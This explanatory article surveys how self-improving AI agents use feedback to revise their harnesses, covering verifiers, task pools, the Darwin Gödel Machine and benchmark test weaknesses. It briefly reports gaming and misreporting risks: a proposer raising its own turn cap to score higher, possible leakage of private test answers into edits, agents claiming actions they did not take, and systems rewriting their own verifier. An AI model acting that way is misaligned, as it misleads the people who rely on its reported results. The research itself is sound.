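# Feedback signals in self-improving agent systems and how they alter the system itself

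## How a self-improving agent works

A self-improving agent system is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks, records how each attempt went, and uses the record to change how it carries out later tasks. So far the tasks are mostly computer work, such as fixing a bug in a code library or setting up a server. Ordinary AI agents also react to what happens during a task, so one that fails a test may correct its code and pass on the second try. But it starts its next task with the same instructions and tools as before, and can make the same mistake again.

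*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-improvement from repairing a program, which changes the agent's product. Self-improvement requires the system to use its own experience to change a reusable part of the agent, and later work must use that change. A stored note that is never used again does not count. The paper also calls for evidence that the later work got better. This last condition is the hard one to meet, and the paper's survey of the field finds that evaluations still mostly measure the results of individual tasks.

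In principle, the reusable parts include the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Many recent systems leave the weights unchanged and modify only the software around the model, where people can read each change and reverse it if necessary.

### The model and its harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, run a command or remember yesterday's conversation. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: instructions, memory, tools, control code and checks.

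Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the harness into four parts. The small harness they built for their own experiments, 142 lines of Python, illustrates each one. One file assembles the text the model receives at every turn, which consists of the instructions and the history so far. In longer runs this part also has to shorten old material, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A second file controls the run by parsing the model's replies and stopping the agent after 12 turns. A third defines the tools: a command line, a file viewer, a file editor and a "finish" command. The fourth is for checks on the work before the agent may stop, though in the starting version it accepts everything.

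Production harnesses run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the choice of harness matters, though less than the choice of model. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which the same model's score varied by between 4.9 and 7.2 points depending on which competitive harness it ran in. Switching models made roughly three times as much difference.

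A system's operating procedures are the parts that govern how it works and that later runs inherit. The harness makes up most of them, so editing it changes every later run.

### The inner loop

In the inner loop, the agent works on one task. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history, and the model replies with a request to use a tool. The harness executes the request, usually inside a container (a computing environment isolated to prevent harm outside it), adds the output to the history and sends the updated history back to the model. This repeats for dozens or hundreds of turns, until the model signals that it is finished or the harness cuts it off. The full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls, outputs, errors and result, is the trajectory, which many papers call a trace.

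In an invented example, an agent must compute the March total from a folder of sales records and write it to a file named total.txt. It lists the folder, opens a few records, notices that the dates come in two formats, writes a short script to reconcile them, and looks for more irregularities. After fifty steps, it prints a plausible total on the screen, reports that the task is complete, and stops without having written total.txt.

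The next part is the verifier, the program or judge that decides whether a run succeeded. In the example, it checks for total.txt, doesn't find it, and returns a fail. It would also have returned a fail if the agent had crashed on its second step, because it checks only what the run left behind.

Verifiers differ in what they can inspect. On the terminal benchmarks in *Veritas*, the verifier receives only the final state of the file system. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, it receives the messages and the state of the database before and after the conversation. When both the messages and the database are relevant to a requirement, Zhang and colleagues' system relies on the database, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't.

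### The outer loop

The outer loop runs over many tasks and produces a new version of the agent. It uses feedback signals, meaning any recorded evidence about a run that can reach the person or program that scores or changes the system. Shah and Kathrotia describe a cycle of four stages.

1. Diagnose. The system runs the current harness on a set of tasks, collects the trajectories and verdicts, and looks for causes that recur. Part of this job is to tell a fault in the harness from a limit of the model. If the model found the right fix and the editing tool rejected its format, the harness is to blame. If every tool worked and every retry still failed on the substance, a new harness will probably not help.
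2. Propose. A proposer, the model or agent that reads the evidence, suggests a change to the harness.
3. Test. The system runs the changed harness on tasks and compares the results with those of the old one. An acceptance test, a rule fixed beforehand, decides whether the change becomes part of the system.
4. Keep or discard. An accepted change usually goes into the harness that all later runs use. Some systems instead store it in an archive of variants, or add a router that picks a harness for each incoming task.

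Suppose several of the sales agent's other runs also ended without an output file. A proposer could add an instruction to create the file first and improve it afterwards. It could also write code that rejects the "finish" command while the file is missing, or a counter that interrupts the agent after a long stretch of exploring. All three changes address the same failure, but the model can ignore only the instruction, because code enforces the other two.

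The example is invented, but the failure is common. Shah and Kathrotia list stopping too early among the most frequent failures of coding and terminal agents. They also list checks for required output files among the mechanisms that automated proposers repeatedly arrive at. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar real case, in which a run ended without its answer file.

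Zhou and colleagues write the two loops as formulas. Let $A_t$ be the agent after $t$ rounds of adaptation, $q$ a task and $E$ its environment. The inner loop is

$$(z_t, \tau_t, f_t) = \text{Execute}(A_t, q, E),$$

where $z_t$ is the product (say, a patched program), $\tau_t$ the trajectory and $f_t$ the feedback. The outer loop computes a candidate and then either adopts it or leaves things as they were:

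$$\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if accepted,} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The update in the second line uses only the record of the work, not the product $z_t$, so a failed run can be more useful to the outer loop than a successful one.

What the loop tries to achieve also has a formula, from Shah and Kathrotia. Write $h$ for a harness, $h_0$ for the one the search began with, $R_x(\tau)$ for the verifier's verdict on task $x$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $C(\tau)$ for the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, that the run consumed. The search is for

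$$\max_h \; \mathbb{E}[R_x(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le B, \quad G(h, h_0) = 1.$$

The goal is to find the harness with the highest expected pass rate among those that stay within a token budget $B$ and pass the acceptance test $G$. The budget matters because a harness can often score higher by letting the model run longer. In one experiment, a proposer without such limits did this by raising the cap from 12 turns to 28.

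The expectation is over all tasks of the relevant kind. Nobody can compute it, so every real system estimates it from a limited set of runs.

### Who proposes the change

For most of the short history of harnesses, the proposer was an engineer who read failed runs and rewrote prompts, tools and retry rules by hand. In a second arrangement, an outside model, typically a stronger one, studies the agent's runs and edits its harness. In a third, the same model solves tasks, then reads its own failures and proposes edits. Some systems mix these arrangements. In the loop that refined *Veritas*, either a model or the researchers proposed one edit per round, and the acceptance test kept four edits in 32 rounds. The survey's definition of self-improvement excludes systems whose updates all come from people, but it allows people to approve a system's own proposals.

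A stronger proposer does not necessarily write much better changes. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models take the proposer's role in turn, while keeping the starting harness and the three task-solving models the same. The average gains from the best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on each of the three benchmarks. On one of them, SkillsBench, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6. In a task they examined closely, both proposers had written essentially the same procedure, and either version was enough to fix the agent's error.

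The 3.1-point difference is small compared with the 36 points that separated the strongest and weakest of the three task-solving models on another benchmark, and Lin and colleagues conclude that money is better spent on the model that solves the tasks. It is more substantial relative to the gains themselves. On SkillsBench, the best proposer produced two and a half times as much improvement as Qwen3-235B, a much larger model.

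Their proposers also edited only skills (reusable written procedures) and, on one benchmark, prompts and memories. They did not edit the tools or the control code, and good control code may well be harder to write. Shah and Kathrotia, who look at harnesses as code, still recommend a stronger outside proposer when the task-solving model is small or works on tasks other than programming.

### Three pools of tasks

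In a careful experiment, researchers divide the tasks into development, validation and test pools. The proposer sees the evidence from the development tasks. The acceptance test uses results from the validation tasks, which the proposer does not see. Researchers run the test tasks only to measure what the finished system can do.

The system validates candidates on tasks the proposer hasn't seen, because a proposer that has read a trajectory can write a rule that fits only that task. Validation tasks catch such rules, but they become less reliable with repeated use. Each time the system tries another candidate on them and keeps the winner, it has another chance to select one that scored well by luck. A third pool of tasks, which the system doesn't use to select candidates, is therefore needed to check whether the improvement is real.

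The task pools are often small. Shah and Kathrotia used 12 development tasks and only 8 validation tasks, so a single validation task moved the pass rate by 12.5 percentage points. They took half of their 40 test tasks from a different software project to see whether the gains carried over.

Names for the pools vary, and "held-out" can mean either test or validation tasks. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses it for 53 test tasks that the improving agent never works on. In *Self-Harness*, the held-out tasks are validation tasks because they are used to choose which edits to keep, so the reported gains are measured partly on tasks used for selection. Lin and colleagues use a stream of tasks instead of fixed pools, and score each task with the harness from before the proposer saw that task's evidence.

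Three benchmarks supply many of these tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an agent can repair real software, using 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code, and its patch must pass the project's own tests. Many experiments use one of two subsets, the 300-task Lite or the 500-task Verified. For Verified, 93 developers screened out flawed tasks, but according to *Veritas* (Zhang and colleagues), 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches a year later.

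Terminal-Bench 2.0 measures how well agents work at the command line, on tasks from compiling code to configuring systems. It has 89 tasks. Each comes with a written instruction, a container, a test suite and a sample solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). *Veritas* uses a newer version, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

AppWorld is a benchmark that tests agents on errands across everyday apps. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) describes nine simulated apps with 457 programming interfaces, and tests that check the state of the data afterwards, including any damage the agent did. The tasks come already divided into pools, which *ProST* (2025) lists as 105 training tasks, 60 validation tasks and 585 test tasks. Of the test tasks, 417 involve apps that the other pools do not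 contain.

### From proofs to observed results

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In its best-known formulation, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), the program changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function, which is a formula for the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The search looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now yields more utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding something better later, so a switch that meets this standard is the best available, relative to the axioms. But the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove.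 Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged such proofs impossible in practice, because even an extra testing tool may help one model and hinder another, and used benchmark results instead. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) also classes STOP, which improves an optimization procedure, as an empirical approach. Schmidhuber's own success-story algorithm had already relied on results in the 1990s, undoing any self-modification that had not led to faster reward. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, take a middle position by replacing the proof with a statistical certificate. This caps the probability that the system ever accepts a change that is no improvement, provided that the tests behind the certificate are valid.

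## Evidence that only scores and evidence that revises

Some of the evidence that a self-improving agent collects is not used to improve it. When the invented sales agent stops without writing total.txt, the verifier's "fail" might only go into a monthly report, where it has no effect on later runs. The same verdict might instead make the system replace this version of the harness with another, or lead a proposer to write an instruction about output files.

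Evidence revises a system if different evidence would have left later runs with different operating procedures. Otherwise it only scores.

"Different evidence" here means evidence that the same runs could have produced, such as a pass instead of a fail. Language models add a complication, because a proposer that reads the same trajectory twice may write two different edits. The comparison therefore has to be between probabilities. Write $H$ for the current operating procedures, $H'$ for those that later runs inherit, and $e$ for the evidence. Then $e$ revises the system if some other possible evidence $e'$ would have changed the odds:

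$$\Pr(H' \mid H, e) \neq \Pr(H' \mid H, e').$$

When an edit fails its acceptance test, the system keeps the old harness. The test results still count as evidence that revises, because better results would have led the system to accept the edit.

Evidence can also revise a system without improving it. Argyris and Schön (1996), in *Organizational Learning II*, a study of how companies and public agencies learn, borrow the term "superstitious learning" for lessons based only on one event having followed another. For example, managers introduce a policy, profits rise, and they credit the policy when the market may have picked up. A proposer can make the same mistake about a harness edit.

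You can often tell which kind of evidence a system has by reading its code. If no component that writes prompts, memory, tools or control code reads a log, the log is used only for scoring. If a component that proposes edits does read it, an experimenter can swap in trajectories from unrelated tasks and see whether the edits change. If they don't, the component was working from general knowledge rather than from the trajectories.

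### Selecting and diagnosing

Evidence can affect which changes a proposer writes, or which of the written changes survive. In diagnosing, different evidence would have produced different candidates. In selecting, the candidates would have been the same, but a different one might have won. With $d$ for the evidence the proposer reads and $v$ for the evidence behind the choice,

$$C = \text{Propose}(H, d), \qquad H' = \text{Select}(C \cup \{H\}, v),$$

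where $C$ is the set of candidates and the old harness $H$ stays in the running.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompt-writing methods that differ in this way. APE generates candidate prompts, scores them on validation examples and keeps the best, so the scores don't affect the wording of any candidate. ProTeGi writes corrections in ordinary language and applies them as edits to the prompt.

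Selection alone carries very little information from the evidence into the harness. Suppose a proposer writes seven candidates without looking at the evidence, and the system then uses validation scores to choose among those seven and the old harness. A choice among eight versions can carry at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, even if the scores come from thousands of steps. The rest of the winning version came from the proposer. Diagnosis doesn't have this limit, since a single error message can supply the exact file name that an instruction needs. But selection doesn't depend on a correct explanation of the failure, which is a good reason to test candidates even after a careful diagnosis.

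Companies face a similar trade-off in their reporting. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, contrasts the figures that reach top managers with the records that people keep close to the work. The figures are abstract and quantitative, which makes departments easy to compare, but they describe results and not the processes behind them. The local records connect a result to the process that produced it, but outsiders struggle to use or compare them. Pass rates have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the figures, and trajectories have much the same ones as the local records. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that end-to-end performance can reveal a failure but often cannot explain it. It adds that evidence about a single component can miss failures that arise where components meet.

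Any type of evidence can be used to score a system or to revise it. A list of passes and fails can help with diagnosis if every failed task involves two date formats. A judge can also read two trajectories and use them only to choose between two harnesses.

Diagnosis can also use successful runs, which contain no fault to find but can still determine what the system records. Among the systems in Gao and colleagues' survey, Agent Workflow Memory records common sequences of actions for the agent to reuse, ExpeL turns past trajectories into rules, and ReasoningBank draws general strategies from both successes and failures.

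### Borderline cases

An agent that corrects its patch after reading a test's error message still starts its next task with the same harness, so the message did not revise the system. Such evidence can save the current run, but it "only scores" in the sense that it leaves later runs unchanged. Gao and colleagues similarly require a self-evolving agent's updates to have a persistent effect on how it acts. They apply this requirement loosely to cover early forms of the idea, so their survey includes Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own answer.

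A reflection that the system discards when the task ends is harder to classify. Suppose an agent gets three attempts at a task. After each failure it writes a note on what went wrong and reads the note before trying again, and the system deletes the notes at the end. If every attempt counts as a run, the notes revised the system for two attempts, but if the whole task is one run, they didn't revise it. Both definitions are coherent, so anyone who claims that an agent learns from reflection needs to state how long the agent keeps the lesson. Counting only runs on later tasks is more useful, and it makes the discarded notes evidence that only scores. Reflexion, whose agents record criticisms of their earlier actions, could fit either category, depending on whether the notes outlast the task.

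Argyris and Schön describe the human version of this case in small software companies and design offices, where a better way of working may exist only in the heads of the people who developed it, and the company loses it when they leave. They call this a "near miss", almost but not quite organizational learning. To count, a lesson has to become part of the members' shared picture of the organization, or of its files, work plans, protocols and other records.

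In best-of-N sampling, the harness makes N attempts at a task, a judge picks the best, and the user receives it. The judge's verdict determines only which output the user gets, and the harness starts the next task unchanged. The verdict would revise the system if the harness also saved the winning attempt as an example for later prompts. The Self-Challenging Agent goes further and changes the model's weights. It sets itself problems, tries to solve them, and trains on the successful trajectories. The verdicts still only select among finished trajectories, but the selected ones become training data.

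Suppose an engineer sees that an agent is five points behind a rival on a public leaderboard and rewrites the agent's prompt. If the engineer would not have rewritten it had the score been better, the score counts as evidence that revises the system. The definition allows a person to make the change.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* grades systems on five levels. At level 1, every change comes from outside the system. At level 2, the system may propose changes or supply diagnostic evidence, but people check and apply the changes, so the survey treats this level as a precursor to self-improvement. Self-improvement proper begins at level 3, where the system proposes, applies and validates its own changes. The engineer's agent is below level 3, and it is at level 1 if it contributed only its score.

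The leaderboard score gave the engineer a reason to replace the old prompt but did not show what was wrong with it, so it acted as a weak form of selection. The diagnosis came from somewhere else, perhaps from trajectories or a hunch. Another drawback is that once the engineer has rewritten the prompt several times and kept whatever raised the score, the leaderboard's tasks have become validation tasks.

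Scores can revise a system even if nobody knows why some variants scored well. If an archive keeps only high-scoring variants and the system later runs or copies them, the scores revise the system through selection, because different scores would have left it with different variants to use. But if the archive keeps every variant and the system picks among them at random, the scores rate the variants without revising the system.

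### Older versions of the distinction

Scoring and revising resemble "summative" and "formative" evaluation, terms from 1960s debates about school curricula, but the two pairs are not equivalent. *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), a German translation of a 1967 essay, separates the goal of evaluation, establishing how good something is, from the roles it can play. In its formative role, the results stay with the team developing the curriculum and help it make improvements. In its summative role, they go to outsiders, such as school officials who must decide whether the finished curriculum justifies its cost. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) repeats an analogy by the evaluator Robert Stake, in which tasting the soup is formative when the cook does it and summative when the guests do.

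Scriven's distinction rightly allows the same piece of evidence to play either role. Clinton and Hattie object to the phrase "formative test" because teachers can interpret any test either way. A verifier's verdict can also be interpreted either way.

But Scriven classifies evaluations by their purpose, which can differ from their effect. A team may collect evidence to improve a curriculum and then ignore it, in which case a formative evaluation has produced evidence that only scores. A summative evaluation can also lead to revision. In Scriven's own example, schools replaced a set of successful but racist primary-school readers from the late 1950s with better books only after a negative summative evaluation. If the system in question is the school system, that evidence revised it by selection.

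A later essay by Scriven (2015), in *Evaluation Revolutions*, adds a "compressive" role, which helps explain why so much selection runs on scores. A course grade condenses three months of a teacher's observations into one letter. St. John's and the University of California at Santa Cruz long refused to do this and wrote prose reports instead. According to Scriven, whoever next had to choose among the students would often turn the prose into a grade, and probably a worse one than the teachers would have given. An acceptance test that has to rank two harnesses must likewise reduce their trajectories to a comparison, however rich they are.

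Argyris and Schön distinguish single-loop from double-loop learning by what changes. In single-loop learning, an organization changes its strategies, or the assumptions behind them, but keeps its values. For instance, when inspectors find a defective product, engineers change its specifications or the way the factory makes it. In double-loop learning, the organization changes its values too. In another of their examples, a chemical company sets up a research division in order to grow, but the division's inventions don't fit the business. Running the division more efficiently would only make matters worse. The managers have to recognize that their wish for growth conflicts with their wish for predictability, and work out what they want.

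Most harness editing is single-loop in this sense, because the proposer changes instructions or tools but not the verifier's standard of success. A double-loop change would alter that standard. This can be legitimate, but Argyris and Schön warn that new values are not necessarily better, which matters a good deal for a system that can rewrite its own verifier.

Single-loop learning can involve either scoring or revising, so the distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning does not separate the two. Argyris's best-known example of single-loop learning is a thermostat that holds a room at 68 degrees. It responds to every reading, but its program never changes, much as an agent that retries a failed test keeps the same harness. The factory inspectors' report is also single-loop, but it changes how the factory makes the product from then on.

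The closest match, and the oldest of the three, is the "ultrastable" system that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described in a 1960 passage quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*. It has two feedback loops. A fast loop constantly connects the system to its environment. A much slower loop acts only when certain variables go outside their limits, resetting the parameters that determine how the system reacts.

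Ashby's example is an autopilot that keeps a plane level through the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll. If someone connects the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot makes every roll worse until the plane is lost. The homeostat, a machine of four linked magnets that Ashby built, would also make the roll worse at first. But once the deviation grew large enough, it would begin changing its own settings and stop when it reached one that brought the plane level.

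The fast loop corresponds to an agent working on a task, and the slow loop to a system that edits the agent's harness. Evidence in the slow loop counts as revising under the definition above. But Ashby's machine can only select. Its settings came from a table of random numbers, and the direction of the roll doesn't affect which setting it tries next. It also stops at the first setting that works, whereas the slow loop of an agent system usually keeps looking for a better one.

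Argyris and Schön took their distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning from Ashby, but double-loop learning is not the same as Ashby's slow loop. They compare double-loop learning to changing the temperature that a thermostat maintains. In Ashby's example, the machine changes how it responds to a roll, but its goal is still level flight. A harness edit under a fixed verifier therefore belongs to Ashby's slow loop and is still single-loop learning.

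### How recent surveys classify feedback

Gao and colleagues describe feedback mainly by its form, as a numerical score or text. They also group methods of improvement into those based on rewards, on imitation of demonstrations, and on populations of competing variants. The form of feedback is a poor guide to how it is used. APE's scores change the prompt permanently, while Self-Refine's written feedback affects only the current answer. SPO, another prompt-writing method in the survey, relies on the model's preferences between pairs of its own outputs, without external scores or human comments. Gao and colleagues' general formula for an update takes in the trajectory and the feedback together, so it covers diagnosing and selecting without distinguishing between them.

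In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide feedback mechanisms into reflective feedback, parametric adaptation and validator-driven feedback. These categories mix sources of evidence (reflection and validators) with what the evidence changes (parameters), so a model that trains on runs approved by a validator would seem to belong in two of them. More helpfully, Liu and colleagues also separate improvement on a particular task, for example through repeated critique, from lasting updates to memory and policy. This is nearly the distinction between scoring and revising, though they count both as self-evolution.

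*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* comes closest to separating diagnosis from selection, because it organizes improvement by stages. In its stages, the system uses evidence first to look for bottlenecks and later to evaluate candidate changes. The scheme does not cover figures that are only reported, which is reasonable in a survey of improvement but leaves out much of what developers measure.

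Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, treat inheritance as a separate category from feedback, the target of the update and external control. The distinction is useful because the same feedback can lead to a change that later versions inherit or to one that disappears. They also caution that repeated optimization is not by itself recursive improvement. A system can use evidence to revise its harness for a hundred rounds without changing the procedure that writes the revisions.

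### Systems compared

The entries for SWE-bench and *Self-Harness* are based on those two papers, and the others come from applying the definition to Gao and colleagues' descriptions. Changes to prompts, memory, weights and harnesses count as persistent if later tasks use them.

| System | Evidence collected | Use made of it | Part altered | Does the change persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent tested on SWE-bench | Results of the project's tests | Scoring | None | No change |
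| Self-Refine | Model's critique of its own answer | Scoring; guides the current answer | None | No |
| Reflexion | Written critiques of earlier actions | Diagnosing, if the notes outlast the task | Notes | Only if later tasks use the notes |
| APE | Scores on validation examples | Selecting | Prompt | Yes |
| SPO | Preferences between pairs of outputs | Selecting | Prompt | Yes |
| ProTeGi | Corrections in ordinary language | Diagnosing | Prompt | Yes |
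| ExpeL | Past trajectories | Diagnosing | Memory | Yes |
| ReasoningBank | Successful and failed runs | Diagnosing | Memory | Yes |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Common sequences of actions | Diagnosing | Memory | Yes |
| Self-Challenging Agent | Verdicts on self-set problems | Selecting training examples | Model weights | Yes |
| *Self-Harness* | Failed runs; validation results | Diagnosing and selecting | Harness | Yes |

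## Test outcomes and scores

Zhou and colleagues examined 108 methods for self-improving coding agents and found that 99 use execution outcomes (the results of running tests, builds and similar checks) to write or choose their updates. Only 55 use diagnostic evidence such as error messages, 43 use judgments from models, and five use judgments from people.

### What a verifier can return

The simplest output is a pass-or-fail verdict for each task. On many benchmarks, that verdict combines several test results. According to the research organization Epoch AI, each SWE-bench task has two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The pass-to-pass tests check that the patch has not broken anything that already worked. A proposer that sees which set failed can tell whether the patch didn't fully fix the issue or broke working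 code.

A failed test usually prints an error message, often with the expected value, the actual value and the line where the program stopped. That line may be far from the cause. Zhou and colleagues point out that a crash in one function can come from an earlier change to another, and that a failed import may come from a problem with the environment rather than the code. They also want systems to record tests that failed and tests that never ran as separate outcomes, because a wrong patch and a broken container need different repairs.

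Where no program can check the work, a model can read it and return a grade, a ranking or a written critique.

### How much a proposer can learn

Information theory sets an upper limit on what a proposer can learn from each kind of output. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose an agent attempts 64 tasks. The number of passes can take 65 values, from 0 to 64, while the full list of passes and failures can take $2^{64}$ forms. The limits are therefore

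$$\log_2 65 \approx 6 \text{ bits for the total}, \qquad \log_2 2^{64} = 64 \text{ bits for the list}.$$

The actual amounts of information are usually smaller. If the agent has a 90% chance of passing each task independently, the list carries about 30 bits and the total about 3. The total doesn't show which tasks the agent failed, so any pattern among the failures is lost.

An error message that correctly names one file out of 4,096 equally likely ones supplies 12 bits, about twice the most that a total score on 64 pass/fail tasks can supply. But bits measure only how far evidence narrows the possibilities, so a long log can contain thousands of bits and still be no help in diagnosing the failure.

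The total number of tasks passed is enough to select between versions. If one version passes 30 of the 64 tasks and another passes 38, the system can keep the second. Choosing one of eight versions by score gives the system at most three bits of information, so 80 rounds of selection can give it up to 240 bits.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine accumulates changes in this way, although it also reads logs. It is a coding agent that edits its own Python code while its underlying language models stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple agent that had only a command line and an editor for viewing or overwriting whole files. They then generated 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel, by repeating five steps.

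1. Choose a parent. The system draws an agent at random from an archive of earlier agents, with better odds for those that have high scores and few working offspring.
2. Diagnose. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. The record includes the parent's log and patch, the benchmark's private tests and their results. The model then proposes one general improvement.
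3. Edit. The parent implements the proposal in its own codebase, which produces a child.
4. Run the benchmark. The child first attempts 10 tasks. On SWE-bench, a child that can still edit code continues to 60 tasks. If it solves more than 40% of them and ranks among the archive's top two, it continues to 200.
5. Retain or discard. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

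For an agent $i$ that solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, the probability of becoming a parent is

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}.$$

An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth of them, so the stronger agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the stronger agent has four working children, its weight drops to 0.1, and the system chooses other agents as parents more often.

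The system therefore uses scores to select which agents reproduce and which get longer tests, and it uses logs to diagnose problems and guide the edits.

Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents using o3-mini on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The search probably favoured agents that happened to suit the 50 tasks. Those tasks were probably no easier than the full set, since the first agent scored about the same on both.

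The discovered improvements were ordinary engineering changes. The editor could now show a range of lines and replace a single string, and the agent began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version | How it differs | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | | 50.0% | 38.0% |
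| Greedy | Always edits the agent with the best score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | The first agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive best shows the effect of scores. It still diagnosed failures from logs but never used a score to choose a parent. It gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Each poor edit became the starting point for the next edit. Choosing only the top scorer as the parent also worked less well than the full system's looser rule. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a greedy search would have abandoned them.

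The fixed-editor run gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so much of the improvement did not require the agent to become better at editing itself. The 11-point difference supports the system's central assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in the Polyglot column unless the altered versions vary much more from run to run. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the fixed-editor and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each.

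None of these versions kept the scores and removed the logs, a comparison that researchers have made with other systems.

Since o1 saw the private tests, an edit could have contained their answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign of this, and some of the gains carried over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. With either of two Claude models in place of o3-mini, it beat the first agent on Polyglot by little more than one point.

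According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a score for a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can still be a good parent if its descendants do well.

### What a pass can hide

A system that selects changes by their test results can also accumulate changes with errors the tests miss. One SWE-bench task is to change how Django, a Python web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a text password. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 patches that passed this test without the conversion but would fail on a numeric password.

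Researchers strengthened the tests for all of SWE-bench Verified. A model first wrote tests for code related to each fix, including lines that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, along with new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes.

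All 30 agents changed rank, and the one in first place fell to fifth. For a system that selects versions by score, these changes matter more than the lower scores, because the system would still pick the best version if weak tests inflated every score equally.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct. Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that required details of the official fix, and they repaired those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that this count of tasks does not show how many valid patches the tests rejected. Excluding those tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches, so the main finding still holds.

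Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of the patches from a GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed, and another in which the average across three systems was 7.8%. The reported rate depends on both the agents and how thoroughly the researchers checked. Changes beyond the fix itself are one warning sign. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), faulty ones accounted for 36.4% of the patches that were certainly wrong.

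Maintainers judge code by more than whether it passes tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have merged only about half of those that passed the tests, even after adjustment for their own inconsistency: they accepted just 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged. Some rejections concerned only style or project conventions, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. But selecting a harness only by test results creates no pressure to produce code that a maintainer would accept.

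Tests can reject correct work as well as accept wrong work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others pass incomplete work. OpenAI's earlier *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that some of that benchmark's tests reject correct fixes. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an estimate by the company Datacurve that SWE-bench Pro's tests accept wrong work 8.5% of the time and reject correct work 24% of the time. Those rates are less certain because Datacurve used a model as the reference and was promoting its own benchmark.

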